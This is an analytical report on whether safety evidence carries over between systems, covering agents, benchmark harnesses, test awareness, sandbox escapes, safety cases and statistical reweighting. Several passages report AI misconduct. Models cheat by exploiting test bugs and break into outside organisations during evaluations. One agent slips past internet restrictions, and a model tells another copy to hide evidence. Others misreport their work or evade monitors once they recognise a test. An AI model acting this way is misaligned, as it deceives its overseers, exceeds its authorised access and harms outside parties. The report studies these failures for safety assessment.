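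Test results for an accounts program that rejects any refund above the price paid can still apply after an agent replaces the clerks who used it. Someone still has to check that the agent's requests resemble the clerks'. A clerk might send 20 requests a day and an agent 20 a second, a rate the old tests may not have covered.

The comparison with classical testing methods is the researchers' own synthesis. Their review counts papers without grading them, and a single reviewer screened them. The counts still show where research is thin. Of the 262 papers, 105 are mainly about behaviour, while only 14 are mainly about whether evidence stays valid over time, which is central to transfer. The system ran in a simulated environment in 175 papers and in a real one in 54.

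### From safe steps to safe runs

An agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a job, and each is a chance to do something unsafe. If each step is safe with a probability of 99.9%, independently of the others, the probability that a run of 1,000 steps contains no unsafe step is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

For a 95% chance of a clean run, no more than about 1 step in 19,500 could be unsafe.

The steps of one run are rarely independent, because they share a goal, a memory and earlier mistakes. Suppose an agent misunderstands its instructions in 5% of runs and 2% of its steps in those runs are unsafe, while its other runs contain no unsafe steps. The average is still one unsafe step in 1,000, but 95% of runs have none. Evaluators therefore can't convert a step error rate into a run error rate without knowing how the errors cluster, just as they can't convert a vision model's frame error rate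 into an accident rate.

Testers can avoid the problem by counting complete runs. Three hundred runs without a failure are evidence that the failure rate is below 1% per run, if the test runs are as long as real jobs. If the test runs had 100 steps and real jobs have 1,000, the upper limit on the failure rate for a real job is nearly 10%, even if the risk per step stays constant. That risk may rise as the agent's memory fills with old information.

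OpenAI found such a gap when its staff began using a model it had trained for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports failures that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of whole runs, and then restored limited access. The new evaluations are good evidence about the failures that prompted them but weaker evidence about new kinds of failure, which may again appear only in long use.

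### Groups of agents

Some owners run several agents together, hoping that one will catch another's mistakes. Suppose three agents each misjudge 10% of refund requests and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on 2.8% of requests. If all three are copies of one model and misjudge the same requests, the majority is wrong on 10%, so the two extra agents cost money without making the system safer.

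Agents can also cause harm together when each agent's actions would be acceptable on their own. One might refund a customer for a broken kettle while another sends a replacement. Mirto and colleagues list conflict, duplicated actions, deadlock and unsafe delay among such failures, such as when a delivery agent and a stock agent issue conflicting shipping instructions. Testing each agent separately would not reveal these failures. A proof that the agents will agree on a decision would not reveal them either. Such a proof does not hold if it assumes that machines fail only by crashing, since an agent can also report unfinished work as done.

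Evidence about a group of agents therefore applies only to the arrangement tested, which includes the number of agents, what each can do and which of them can communicate. Adding an agent or giving two agents a shared notebook creates a new system to test.

### How the harness and the scoring change a result

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own model, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores at several levels of reasoning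 effort, including these:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort and the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort and the Standard harness. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with its maker's own tools.

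People soon overlooked this difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness. OpenAI had already reported, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that keeping earlier reasoning and condensing long conversations greatly raised Sol's score too.

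Scoring can matter just as much. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task ruled out. The time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400) when it discarded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It also believes the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

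ARC Prize and METR measured what models can do, and a high score on either test is not evidence that a model is safe or unsafe. But developers sometimes argue that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a certain harm. A result from a weak harness could support that argument until a customer connects the model to a better harness. METR concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in capabilities rather than on its unstable measurement.

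The problem also affects proposals for regulating the most capable models. In December 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models cross agreed capability thresholds. According to InfoCom's Greek article *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, combined with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. It also wouldn't distinguish between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 arrangements, because both use the same underlying model.

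### Safety results that change with use, language and version

A chat test measures what a model writes, but an agent's safety depends on what it does over many steps. A model that refuses an openly harmful request may still carry it out if a user splits it into requests that each look harmless. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how models behave in real situations. Anthropic called for tests that follow a conversation as it develops.

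Language is part of a model's environment too. Suppose a model fails to refuse 1% of harmful requests in English and 20% in a language that was rare in its training data. If 2% of users write in that language and the rest write in English, the overall failure rate is about 1.4%, close to the English rate. In a country where everyone writes in that language, the rate is 20%. A buyer there needs a test in the local language, marked by people or graders who understand it well.

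Safety results can also change greatly between versions. After the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, described below, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. A buyer would need to know whether Astra also ran without safeguards and how many cases there were, since no failures in 30 cases is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 10%.

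The improvement did not last. Less than a month after Astra's release, OpenAI cancelled its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the new model had got worse in two areas. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe. So even a minor version update can undo the behaviour that a test was built to check. If a supplier updates the model automatically, the customer's test evidence may be about a version that is no longer running.

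### When a model recognises a test

Nearly all test evidence assumes that the system will behave the same way in use. A pressure controller can't distinguish inputs supplied by an engineer from those of a real reactor, but a language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, because tests often contain artificial names, unusually convenient opportunities to misbehave or leftover test code.

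Let r be the proportion of test cases that the model recognises as tests, and m the rate at which it misbehaves when it doesn't think anyone is testing it. If it always behaves well in a test it recognises, the measured failure rate is

(1 − r) × m.

If a model recognises 90% of tests (r), never fails in those, and fails 5% of the time in use (m), the test gives a failure rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the rate in use. Of 3,000 trials without a failure, only 300 would be ones the model did not recognise as tests, so the upper limit on the failure rate in use would be 1% instead of 0.1%. If the model recognises every test, the trials provide no evidence about its behaviour in use, however many are run.

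This is the worst case, since a model may recognise a test and behave no differently. Testers can compare how the model behaves when its written reasoning mentions a test and when it doesn't. But the obvious tests may also be the most extreme, and a model may recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning.

When METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol, it had access to the model's raw reasoning and observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the test environment, though it didn't report how often these occurred. OpenAI also told METR about incidents, including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR nevertheless found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more if future models showed far less misbehaviour,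 since they might have learned to avoid detection.

This makes good results difficult to interpret. Astra's 0% could mean that it respects limits, that it recognised the test, or some of both, and the score alone can't show which. One objection to METR's argument is that it seems to count against a model whether or not the model misbehaves. METR answers that evidence has to come from inside the company, because a traditional evaluation before release can't show whether training has made a model safer or only better at evading the monitors. An outside buyer can't obtain that evidence and has to rely on someone who can.

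### The evaluation incidents disclosed in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while under evaluation. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes an unreleased model that accessed external systems during an internal cybersecurity test. The test relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep the model away from everyone outside, but the model could still reach a real organisation.

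Anthropic disclosed the same month that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* lists this with the Hugging Face breach and 19 instances in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had tried attacks. The 19 instances prove that the behaviour occurs, but we can't tell how often without the number of runs.

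In both companies' incidents, the descriptions of the environment and of the model's authority were false. A tester who believes that a model can affect only simulated machines will accept behaviour that would be unacceptable on real ones, and may not watch closely enough to stop it.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability as reasons for stronger safeguards. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold and stopped research in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access, until it had assessed each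 case. New monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

The description of the environment was still not fully accurate after the new precautions. In September, during training, an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

A sandbox's record of containing every earlier model depends on what those models could do, and a more capable model may find a gap that they couldn't. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape, reach the internet or communicate with agents that the sandbox is meant to isolate from them. If they fail, that is useful evidence about those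 models and that sandbox, though they may have missed a gap.

### OpenAI's guidelines for a training safety case

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published by OpenAI on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable). Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company admits that it is difficult to make a safety case as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

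The technical part covers alignment (training a model to act as people intend), containment and monitoring. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* says that developers should review the training data, penalise models that exploit flaws in their tasks, and track whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide it. Developers should attack their own sandboxes using partly trained versions of the new model, and store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them.

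*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese article by 卜, sets out the management rules. Training should stop automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. Another team member looks for weaknesses in the safety case, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. The company should have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. After a serious incident, researchers should run experiments to look for the cause, and the company should publish its findings.

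These guidelines cover reinforcement learning, not a model's later use by staff or customers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a safety case as an argument about a given operational context, so this restriction is reasonable, but it limits what a buyer can conclude from the result. By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before each new stage. During training it relies heavily on sandboxing and monitoring, while alignment and controls on the wider system become more important as the model gains access. A training safety case that relies mostly on the sandbox therefore provides little evidence about the safety of an agent with access to a customer's files.

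Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubts that the method is ready for advanced AI. Safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary between the system and its environment and stating the conditions in which the system will work. Long argues that applying such methods to a highly capable AI system immediately raises unsolved scientific problems. The July incidents give some support to this view, since the boundary around the models was not where their developers had drawn it. The incidents also suggest that a simpler check of what the models could reach would have helped, without any new science.

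Outside scrutiny is still limited. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, whether strong tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. The last point is especially important, because a clean test result is weaker evidence if the model recognised the test. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praises the choice of assessors but objects that they have less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

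thezvi writes that fully carrying out the guidelines would be a great improvement, but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an incident whenever a model intends or attempts something harmful, even if a safeguard stops it. This would make the evidence much more useful for transfer. If a model tries to leave its sandbox in 20 of 1,000 runs and the sandbox stops 19 of those attempts, counting only escapes gives a failure rate of 0.1%. A customer who runs the same model without that sandbox needs the rate of attempts, which is 2%.

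## How to judge whether a piece of evidence carries over

Evidence often depends on conditions that may be missing in the target system, as a count of sandbox escapes depends on the sandbox. An assessor can check for them in four steps:

1. State the target claim, including its conditions and any number.
2. List the assumptions under which the evidence supported the claim about the source system.
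3. Compare the four-part descriptions of the two systems, and note every difference that could make an assumption false.
4. Test each assumption on the target.

Suppose a hospital wants to replace its sepsis classifier with a language model that reads patients' notes. Last year, the classifier issued 4,000 alerts, and nurses reached the bedside within 15 minutes for 95% of them. The target claim is that nurses will do the same for at least 90% of the language model's alerts.

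To find the assumptions, the assessor goes through each of last year's conditions and asks whether the 95% would still support the claim if that condition changed. The figure depended on the number of alerts, the share that were false, the number of nurses on duty and the pagers that delivered the messages. Comparing the descriptions reveals another assumption. The classifier's alerts gave only a name and a bed number, but the language model adds a sentence of explanation, which could wrongly suggest that there is no hurry. Nobody had listed the assumption that alerts don't discourage a quick response, because the classifier's alerts couldn't have done so.

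The hospital can test several of these assumptions by running the language model for two weeks without showing its alerts to staff. Suppose it produces 150 alerts, about as many as the classifier would and with a similar share of false ones, but 9 contain misleading reassurance. If nurses came late to all 9 and responded to the rest as before, they would arrive in time for about 89% of alerts, just short of the target. The hospital could then make a weaker claim, or remove the explanations so that the assumption is true again.

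The result of the four steps is one of four outcomes:

- The evidence carries whole if every assumption holds for the target.
- It carries at a discount if an assumption holds only partly, and the assessor can put a limit on how much difference that makes.
- It carries only as a method if the result doesn't apply but people can obtain a new one in the same way. This saves them from designing a new test, but they still have to run it.
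- It does not carry if an assumption is false and nobody can limit the effect. An assumption that nobody has tested should count as false until someone tests it.

How well a piece of evidence carries over also depends on the claim it is used to support. The 95% figure still supports the claim about nurses, but less strongly. It gives no support to a claim about how many cases of sepsis the language model will find.

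### Eight examples

The source and target belong to different classes in the first five rows of this table and to the same class in the last three.

| Evidence | Source | Target | Deciding assumption | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration record of a pressure sensor | Deterministic controller | Language model that reads the same sensor | The model gets the same readings, in the same units and without delay | Carries whole |
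| Proof that a limiter never opens a valve beyond 80% | Deterministic controller | Neural network that uses the same limiter | No command can bypass the limiter | Carries whole |
| 40 dangerous pressure rises in twenty years | Plant with its old controllers | The same plant, with a language model advising operators | The advice doesn't change how often pressure rises | Carries at a discount |
| A method of hazard analysis | Pedestrian detector | Agent that issues refunds | The method's questions cover the agent's ways of failing | Carries only as a method |
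| A miss rate of 20% | Sepsis classifier | Language model that reads the same patients' notes | The two systems miss equally many cases, which is what the hospital needs to find out | Does not carry |
| Injury crashes per million miles | Driverless cars in five areas | The same cars in a sixth area | Streets and other road users are similar | Carries at a discount |
| Local robustness proofs | Pedestrian detector | The same detector after retraining | The weights have not changed | Carries only as a method |
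| Proof that replicas agree | Database whose machines fail only by stopping | The same software on machines that may send false messages | Faulty machines only stop | Does not carry |

Evidence transfers most easily between classes when it concerns something outside the part that computes the output, such as a sensor, a limiter or the plant itself. A miss rate depends on that computation, so a system that computes its output differently needs a new measurement.

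Hazard analysis is useful for any class of system because the hazards are in the environment. Engineers take each message or flow in a design and ask what would happen if it came late, came twice, had the wrong value or never came. They can reuse most of these questions for a different class, but they have to work out the answers again. A late message from a pedestrian detector could mean late braking, while a repeated message from the refund agent could pay a customer twice. For the agent, engineers also need to ask what would happen if someone wrote a message to mislead it.

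### The argument against transfer across classes

Some people would reject any transfer of a failure rate between classes. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Evidence supports a claim only if its assumptions are true.
2. Systems of different classes always differ in some of those assumptions.
3. A failure rate measured on a system of one class therefore can't support a claim about a system of another.

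The statement about assumptions is hard to dispute, since a correct stability proof can be useless for a reactor with a different coefficient. The weak point is the word "always", because one pair of systems from different classes that share every relevant assumption would refute it.

The best example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn. An optimisation program worked out the best action for each situation and stored the results in a table. The table for horizontal turns takes up more than 2 gigabytes even after engineers reduced it by a factor of about 180, while recent flight computers have about 512 megabytes of memory (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*). Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. In this report's terms, the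 table is a deterministic controller and the networks are classifiers.

The early prototype has 45 networks with 300 neurons (simple arithmetic units) each, which is small enough for exact verification. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a program that could check such networks over whole ranges of inputs, for example to verify that a network commands a turn whenever another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes a method that divides the inputs into regions where a network behaves like a simple linear formula. For two of the ten desired properties, the method identified the networks that violated them after checking one region of each network. A learned system can therefore sometimes support the kind of proof that people associate with controllers.

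Christensen and colleagues checked a simplified version for complete agreement with its table. They divided the inputs into a grid of 53,792 points for each of 40 sets of conditions and ran the networks at every point. On average, the networks matched the table at 99.65% of points. They stored the correct answers for the remaining points in a small table that overrides the networks. The combined system takes up less than 5 megabytes and agrees with the original table at every grid point.

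Suppose engineers had measured a collision rate for the original table, rounding each situation to the nearest grid point. The combined system would give the same advice in every encounter, so the rate would still apply in full, even though neural networks now produce most of the answers. A change in the class of system therefore does not always prevent evidence from carrying over.

However, whether evidence carries over depends partly on the conditions in which it was gathered. The original software blends the values of neighbouring grid points, whereas the combined system uses only the value at the nearest point, so a rate measured with blending would not fully carry over. The simplified version also assumes that both aircraft fly at about 61 metres per second, while the standard for the real system covers speeds from 0 to about 309 metres per second.

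Showing that a network matches the table, or satisfies a list of properties, also doesn't prove that aircraft will stay apart. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that a safety guarantee has to include how the aircraft moves in response to the network's advice. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the prototype networks this way. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys instantly and an intruder that flies straight, then worked backwards from every possible near-collision to see whether an encounter could lead to it.

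Even for the same network, a proof about individual pieces of advice doesn't carry over to whole encounters. Bak and Tran looked for encounters in which collision-avoidance networks allowed a near-collision, and usually found one in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the networks turned it back. Random simulation was much worse at finding such cases. When the aircraft were changing height relative to each other, 150 million simulated encounters produced no near-collision with the protected aircraft flying faster than about 105 metres per second, but Bak and Tran found one at 294 metres per second. They could prove safety only under narrower conditions, such as when the protected aircraft flew at about 305 to 366 metres per second, the top of its range, or when the two aircraft kept to fixed speeds of about 61 and 56 metres per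 second. These proofs also apply only to a version of the system that rounds its inputs.

### Fixed weights and what class names leave out

Controllers and AI can both be repeatable. A network with fixed weights does the same arithmetic every time, and a language model's replies vary mainly because a program draws each token at random. Aerospace America reports that a panel of aviation experts, whose moderator worked for a company that makes AI for aircraft, called it a myth that all AI is non-deterministic. The panel also rejected the idea that certifying AI on aircraft would need a whole new set of assurance methods.

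The repeatability holds only for the same hardware and software. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of the steps can matter. In a common number format, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ gives 0 if the computer adds first and 1 if it subtracts first. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how this makes it hard to judge whether a verification tool has found a real violation. An input very close to the boundary between two answers can fall on either side, depending on how a computer runs the network. The organisers fixed the software version and platform to make their verdicts reproducible. Borderline inputs may therefore need to be checked again when a verified network moves to a new chip.

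Complete verification takes more than repeatability. The collision-avoidance networks also have few inputs and a complete specification, and most learned systems have neither. A pedestrian detector with fixed weights is just as repeatable, but there are about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible grey images of even 100 by 100 pixels, and no table lists which of them show a pedestrian.

Whether evidence carries over depends on whether the assumptions behind it still hold, and a system's class is only a rough guide to that. This also explains why software reused from Ariane 4 failed in Ariane 5, even though both rockets belong to the same class.

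A sceptic about transfer can still object that people never list every assumption. Engineers who test a pressure controller don't write down that it can't recognise a test, because the idea wouldn't occur to them. Many such unwritten assumptions also hold for other controllers but may not hold for a language model. This is a good reason to presume that failure rates measured in one class of system don't apply to another until someone shows that they do. It is also a reason to check whether each of the target system's failures could have spoiled the original evidence.

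### The dispute over safety engineering for frontier AI

The same disagreement arises over whole methods. Specialists differ over how well the methods that safety engineers developed for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants suit the most capable general-purpose models.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) says that traditional assurance needs a near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for learned systems. They would trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with guards, which are separate, simpler checks that can block or replace its output. They acknowledge that this approach has limits. A guard on a self-driving car, for example, has to locate other vehicles, which usually requires AI.

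Bloomfield and Rushby's *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) sets out how engineers develop a critical system. They describe the environment, decide what the system must do, look for hazards, write safety requirements and confirm that these address the hazards. Then they specify how the system will work and verify that it meets the requirements. Specification and verification are hard for any learned system, because nobody knows in enough detail how it produces its outputs. For a general-purpose model, the earlier steps are hard too, because the developer doesn't know where customers will use it. Bloomfield and Rushby would leave those steps to the companies that build applications.

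Aviation's failures have also come from the earlier steps. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, verification failures have caused no accidents of modern aircraft, and all the failures trace to safety requirements that didn't address the hazards, as with MCAS. In 2024 they examined company and government frameworks for AI and found that these covered only weak forms of assurance, such as adversarial testing. Developers fixed problems by adjusting the model, which Bloomfield and Rushby criticize because it relies on the model to guard against its own failures.

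Researchers at the University of York are more willing to make an argument about the model itself. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) hold that established safety practice applies to both narrow and frontier systems. Their balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG) safety case links arguments about ethics, the whole system and the model. For example, if doctors worry that a system will recommend giving patients with high blood pressure a drug that raises it further, developers can penalise that recommendation in training. The safety case then records the link between the doctors' concern and the penalty.

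In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) also defend safety cases but criticise how people apply them to frontier AI. Supporters cite the record of safety cases in aviation and nuclear power, but in much of their work they judge a finished model by whether tests reveal anything dangerous. Aircraft engineers reduce the chance of harm throughout design and don't rely only on test aircraft not crashing. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers can't draw support from the older industries' record if they adopt the name "safety case" without the methods.

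Other researchers object to safety cases themselves. Feakins and colleagues report that Greenblatt thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and would prefer that developers focus on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer could make one persuasive argument and then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence from the start of development until the system is retired. That answers Bowen's objection, but not Long's about unsolved scientific problems.

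Using aviation and nuclear power to support safety cases for AI is itself a transfer, and only the method carries over. Even in those industries, the evidence for safety cases is thin. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics have found no robust evidence that safety cases are effective as a form of regulation, and that people adopt them because they seem sensible. A bank or hospital that knows how it will use a model can still analyse the hazards, but nobody yet understands models well enough to verify them. A convincing safety case is therefore much more realistic for an agent that can refund at most £20 than for a frontier model in every possible use.

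### Steel's circle

Testing the assumptions can take as much work as collecting new evidence. Researchers call this problem the extrapolator's circle, and the philosopher Daniel Steel has written about it. Khosrowi (2019) explains in *Extrapolation of causal effects* that anyone who applies a result from one population to another has to know that the two are alike in the ways that matter. Finding this out may require so much information about the second population that the information would answer the question without the original study.

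The sepsis classifier is an example of this circularity. To show that its miss rate applies at a new hospital, an assessor has to show that patients with similar records are equally likely to have sepsis there. This requires confirmed diagnoses for a sample of the new hospital's patients. But with those diagnoses, the assessor could measure the miss rate directly by running the classifier on the same patients' records.

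Steel proposes comparing only the stages at which the two populations are likely to differ, particularly a late stage that every effect has to pass through. His example is aflatoxin B1, a poison produced by mould that causes cancer in several kinds of animal. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. Researchers didn't need to trace every chemical step in humans, because if the poison's effect reached the late stage, no earlier difference between humans and animals could have blocked it.

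Khosrowi doubts that this helps with predictions. In the aflatoxin case, researchers already had data on people who had been exposed to the poison and developed cancer. An official who wants to know whether free mosquito nets will reduce malaria in a new region has no such data if nobody there has a net. People might use the nets for fishing instead. Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the process separately, such as whether the insecticide kills local mosquitoes, and asking residents what they would do with a net.

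A buyer who has not yet installed an AI system is in the same position as the official. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, Trott sees many difficulties in language model research as questions about the limits of extrapolation. Testing parts separately helps when they behave the same way together, but an agent's parts often don't.

Checking whether evidence carries over sometimes takes nearly as much work as gathering new evidence, and sometimes far less. To reuse the reactor's stability proof, an engineer needs only a few measurements, which is much less work than designing a new controller and proving it stable. To reuse an agent's failure rate, an assessor has to find out how the agent handles the new customers' requests, and the only reliable way is to test it on a sample of them. If checking the assumptions takes as much work as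 a new test, it is better to run the new test.

### Proven in use and substantial equivalence

Official rules for reuse are meant to avoid repeating all the original work. One lets a manufacturer argue that a component is proven in use, meaning that its operating record can replace some of the evidence a safety standard would otherwise require. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4, the strictest. According to *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015), a level 1 claim requires 300,000 operating hours without a dangerous failure. By the rule of three, this supports a dangerous failure rate below 1 in 100,000 hours.

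For safety integrity levels 3 and 4, the railway standard EN 50129 recommended a million hours of operation and at least two years' experience, along with a safety analysis and detailed records of even minor changes. A million hours without a failure supports a failure rate below 3 per million hours. Level 4 normally requires a rate below 1 per 100 million hours, which is at least 300 times lower, so most of the evidence for the claim has to come from the analysis.

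Schäbe and Braband explain why such a record can predict anything about software. A fault stays in the program until certain inputs trigger it. If the inputs arrive at random from a steady mix, and the faults are rare and independent, failures occur at a constant average rate. The argument therefore needs these conditions:

- The old and new environments are similar, and the record covers their typical variations.
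- The components are similar. A version with a bug fixed usually counts as a different component.
- People can observe every failure, and they record it.
- People record how long each unit was in use, including when it was out of service.

The reuse of software on Ariane 5 violated the condition about the environment. The Therac-25's record was too short. Schäbe and Braband roughly estimate that it had given about 50,000 treatments before its first overdose. Even if each had lasted an hour, the total would be only a sixth of the hours needed for level 1.

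Language models would struggle to meet any of these conditions except the number of hours, which they can reach misleadingly fast. A thousand copies of an office assistant would run for 300,000 hours in less than two weeks, without operating through the end of a tax year. Each update from the supplier would restart the count. Wrong answers that looked plausible would go unrecorded, and attackers don't choose their inputs at random.

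The other rule, substantial equivalence, applies to many medical devices in the United States. A manufacturer can get permission to sell a new device by comparing it with one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate, and that its technology doesn't raise different questions of safety or effectiveness.

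Even a sound comparison with an older device, called the predicate, can prove little, because the predicate may never have had a thorough clinical trial. It may have reached the market through comparison with a still older device. Small differences can build up along this chain. If each comparison could miss a 10% rise in the failure rate, the rate could reach 2.6 times the original after ten generations, even though every device closely resembled the one before. Comparing the newest device directly with the oldest would reveal the increase.

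The condition about different questions is the most useful part of the rule for AI because it makes people look beyond a shared purpose. A sepsis classifier and a language model that reads notes may have the same intended use, but the language model can invent a symptom, follow an instruction pasted into a patient's notes, or reassure a nurse who needs to act quickly. The hospital did not have to consider any of these risks when it tested the classifier.

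## How to calculate the credit that old evidence deserves

When old evidence applies only partly to a new system, an assessor has to work out how much credit to give it. If only the mix of conditions has changed, she can recalculate the failure rate from the old results. If she doubts that the old results apply at all, she has to put a number on that doubt, and the credit depends heavily on the number she chooses.

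### Reweighting by condition

Suppose a driverless car fails on 1 in 100,000 trips in dry weather (10⁻⁵) and 1 in 10,000 in rain (10⁻⁴). In a city where 10% of trips are wet, its overall failure rate is

0.9 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ = 1.9 × 10⁻⁵.

In a city where 40% of trips are wet, the same car has a failure rate of

0.6 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.4 × 10⁻⁴ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵.

The owner can work this out before the car drives in the second city, using only local weather and traffic records. The calculation assumes that the wet rate and the dry rate are each the same in both cities.

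Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call this kind of equation a transport formula. In their example, researchers run a medical trial in Los Angeles and want to apply the result to New York, where people are older on average:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z), summed over every age group z.

Here y is the outcome, do(x) means imposing treatment x, and the asterisk marks New York. The effect within each age group comes from Los Angeles, and the share of people in each group comes from New York. For the car, y is a failure, do(x) is putting the car on the road, and z is the weather.

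Reweighting can also make the result less precise. Suppose the old record contains 300,000 trips without a failure, of which 30,000 were wet. The zero-failure bound on the failure rate is 1 in 100,000 for the old mix of wet and dry trips, but any weakness might appear only in rain, where the bound is 1 in 10,000. If 40% of trips in the new city are wet, the bound on the overall rate rises to 4 in 100,000.

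### When the rates within each condition change

A condition may stand in for something else that matters more. In Pearl and Bareinboim's second example, the researchers know people's language skills but not their ages. If age determines how people respond to the treatment, and New Yorkers are older than people in Los Angeles with the same level of skill, the effect at that level will differ between the cities.

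A single rate for wet trips can hide a difference in the same way. Suppose the car fails on 1.8 in 10,000 wet trips at night but only 0.2 in 10,000 wet trips by day. Half of the wet trips in the first city are at night, which gives the wet rate of 1 in 10,000. If 90% of the wet trips in the second city are at night, the wet rate there is 1.64 in 10,000, and the overall rate is 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. The assessor could correct this by calculating separate rates for night and day as well as for wet and dry, if the old record has enough trips of each kind.

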